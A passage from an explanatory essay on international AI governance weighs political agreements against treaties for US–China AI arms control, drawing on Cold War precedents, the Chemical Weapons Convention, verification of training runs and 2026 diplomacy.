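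Anthropic's lobbying gave critics some grounds for suspicion. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block only models that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies that it had promoted since June.

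### The case for starting with a political agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021). These included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons and rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A 2023 workshop report by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, extended the idea to AI companies. Its measures include crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and joint exercises in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

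The United States and China have agreed to versions of two of these ideas, the hotline and human control, and neither needed ratification. This is decent evidence that rivals can start with small political commitments. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hold back even these.

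Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant make the broader case for informal rules in *Toward the Agile and Comprehensive International Governance of AI and Robotics* (2019). They argue that technology changes faster than treaties can, so governments should rely largely on softer instruments that they can revise quickly. This argument is strong for AI, because a training threshold that made sense when negotiations began could be out of date by the time the last parliament ratified the treaty.

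But a political agreement can also be slow to revise, as the blocked updates to the Vienna Document show, and a treaty can be easier to revise than its critics suggest. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020 without new ratifications. If a party objects to such a technical change, the others can still adopt it by a two-thirds vote. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for its thresholds, which would make it easier to update than a political document whose revision any one state can block.

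### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty want limits that governments must enforce at home. In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a treaty to cap the computing power used to train any model. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues instead propose an international body to certify that each country's regulators meet agreed standards. Members would refuse to trade in certain AI products with countries that failed. This design suits an industry of private companies because the daily work falls to national regulators, which have the power to enter buildings.

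A treaty can require each member to make violations a crime, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. This could help detect violations as well as punish them, because an engineer who is asked to hide a training run is more likely to report it if hiding it is illegal and the law protects whistleblowers. Governments could pass the same laws after a political agreement, but they would have no legal obligation to do so.

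A treaty might also last longer than a political promise. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting large training runs lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and a president could drop a political promise to China just as easily. But presidents have also left treaties, including the INF Treaty and Open Skies. Domestic law offers better protection because a president cannot repeal an act of Congress, although an administration can neglect to enforce one.

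In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so governments must stop its development everywhere and be willing to use force against a country that refuses. If they are right, a single missed violation could be catastrophic, so catching most violations would not be enough. If inspectors caught nine in ten secret training runs and five developers each tried one, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one escaped detection. These figures are invented, but they show why inspection methods that were adequate for counting tank brigades might not be adequate for AI.

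In his essay, Amodei rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safely. The disagreement about legal form therefore depends partly on how dangerous one breach would be. Someone who expects AI risks to grow gradually can accept an imperfect political agreement and improve it. For someone who expects a single secret project to be fatal, such an agreement may even be harmful if governments wrongly believe it protects them. A treaty would not solve this problem by itself, because legal status does not help a sensor distinguish AI training from other computing work.

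### How far the European comparison holds

The Stockholm measures worked mainly by giving neighbours reassuring information. Information about AI training may have the opposite effect. A government that learns a rival will finish a much stronger model in ten weeks has a reason to speed up its own work, even if the notice is accurate. Monitoring alone could therefore make a race worse, so an AI agreement would probably need limits as well as monitoring from the start.

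A politically binding agreement can include limits, as the Vienna Document does by capping large exercises. But those caps hardly affect today's armies, and a useful limit on AI would stop companies from doing something they badly want to do. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a modest example. Sixty days would give inspectors time to check a finished training run before the new model began to speed up research. A leading company would lose two months of its advantage, so each country would want proof that the other's companies were waiting too.

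Choosing a political commitment over a treaty would save less time for AI than it did in Europe. The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in AI, and a treaty between two countries, like the INF Treaty, needs far fewer ratifications than one among thirty-five. A two-country agreement would also lack the neutral states that mediated in Stockholm, and it would end as soon as either side left.

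Other countries would still have some influence. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. A wider agreement could cover those data centres, but each new member would make consensus harder.

The hardest condition to meet is that leaders must want the reassurance. Gorbachev overruled his generals because he wanted further agreements with the West. But in September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen summit, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent believes China is probably many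 years behind in making its own. Washington has a reason to refuse inspections, since they would show the Chinese side how the leading American sites work and might show Americans little new. China has a reason too, since inspectors who count its chips would learn how well the export controls are working.

These attitudes could change after a serious accident, or if both governments began to fear losing control of their own systems. Bessent's agenda for the dialogue includes exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, which would at least give each side's experts practice in judging the other's work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but neither government has publicly proposed inspections.
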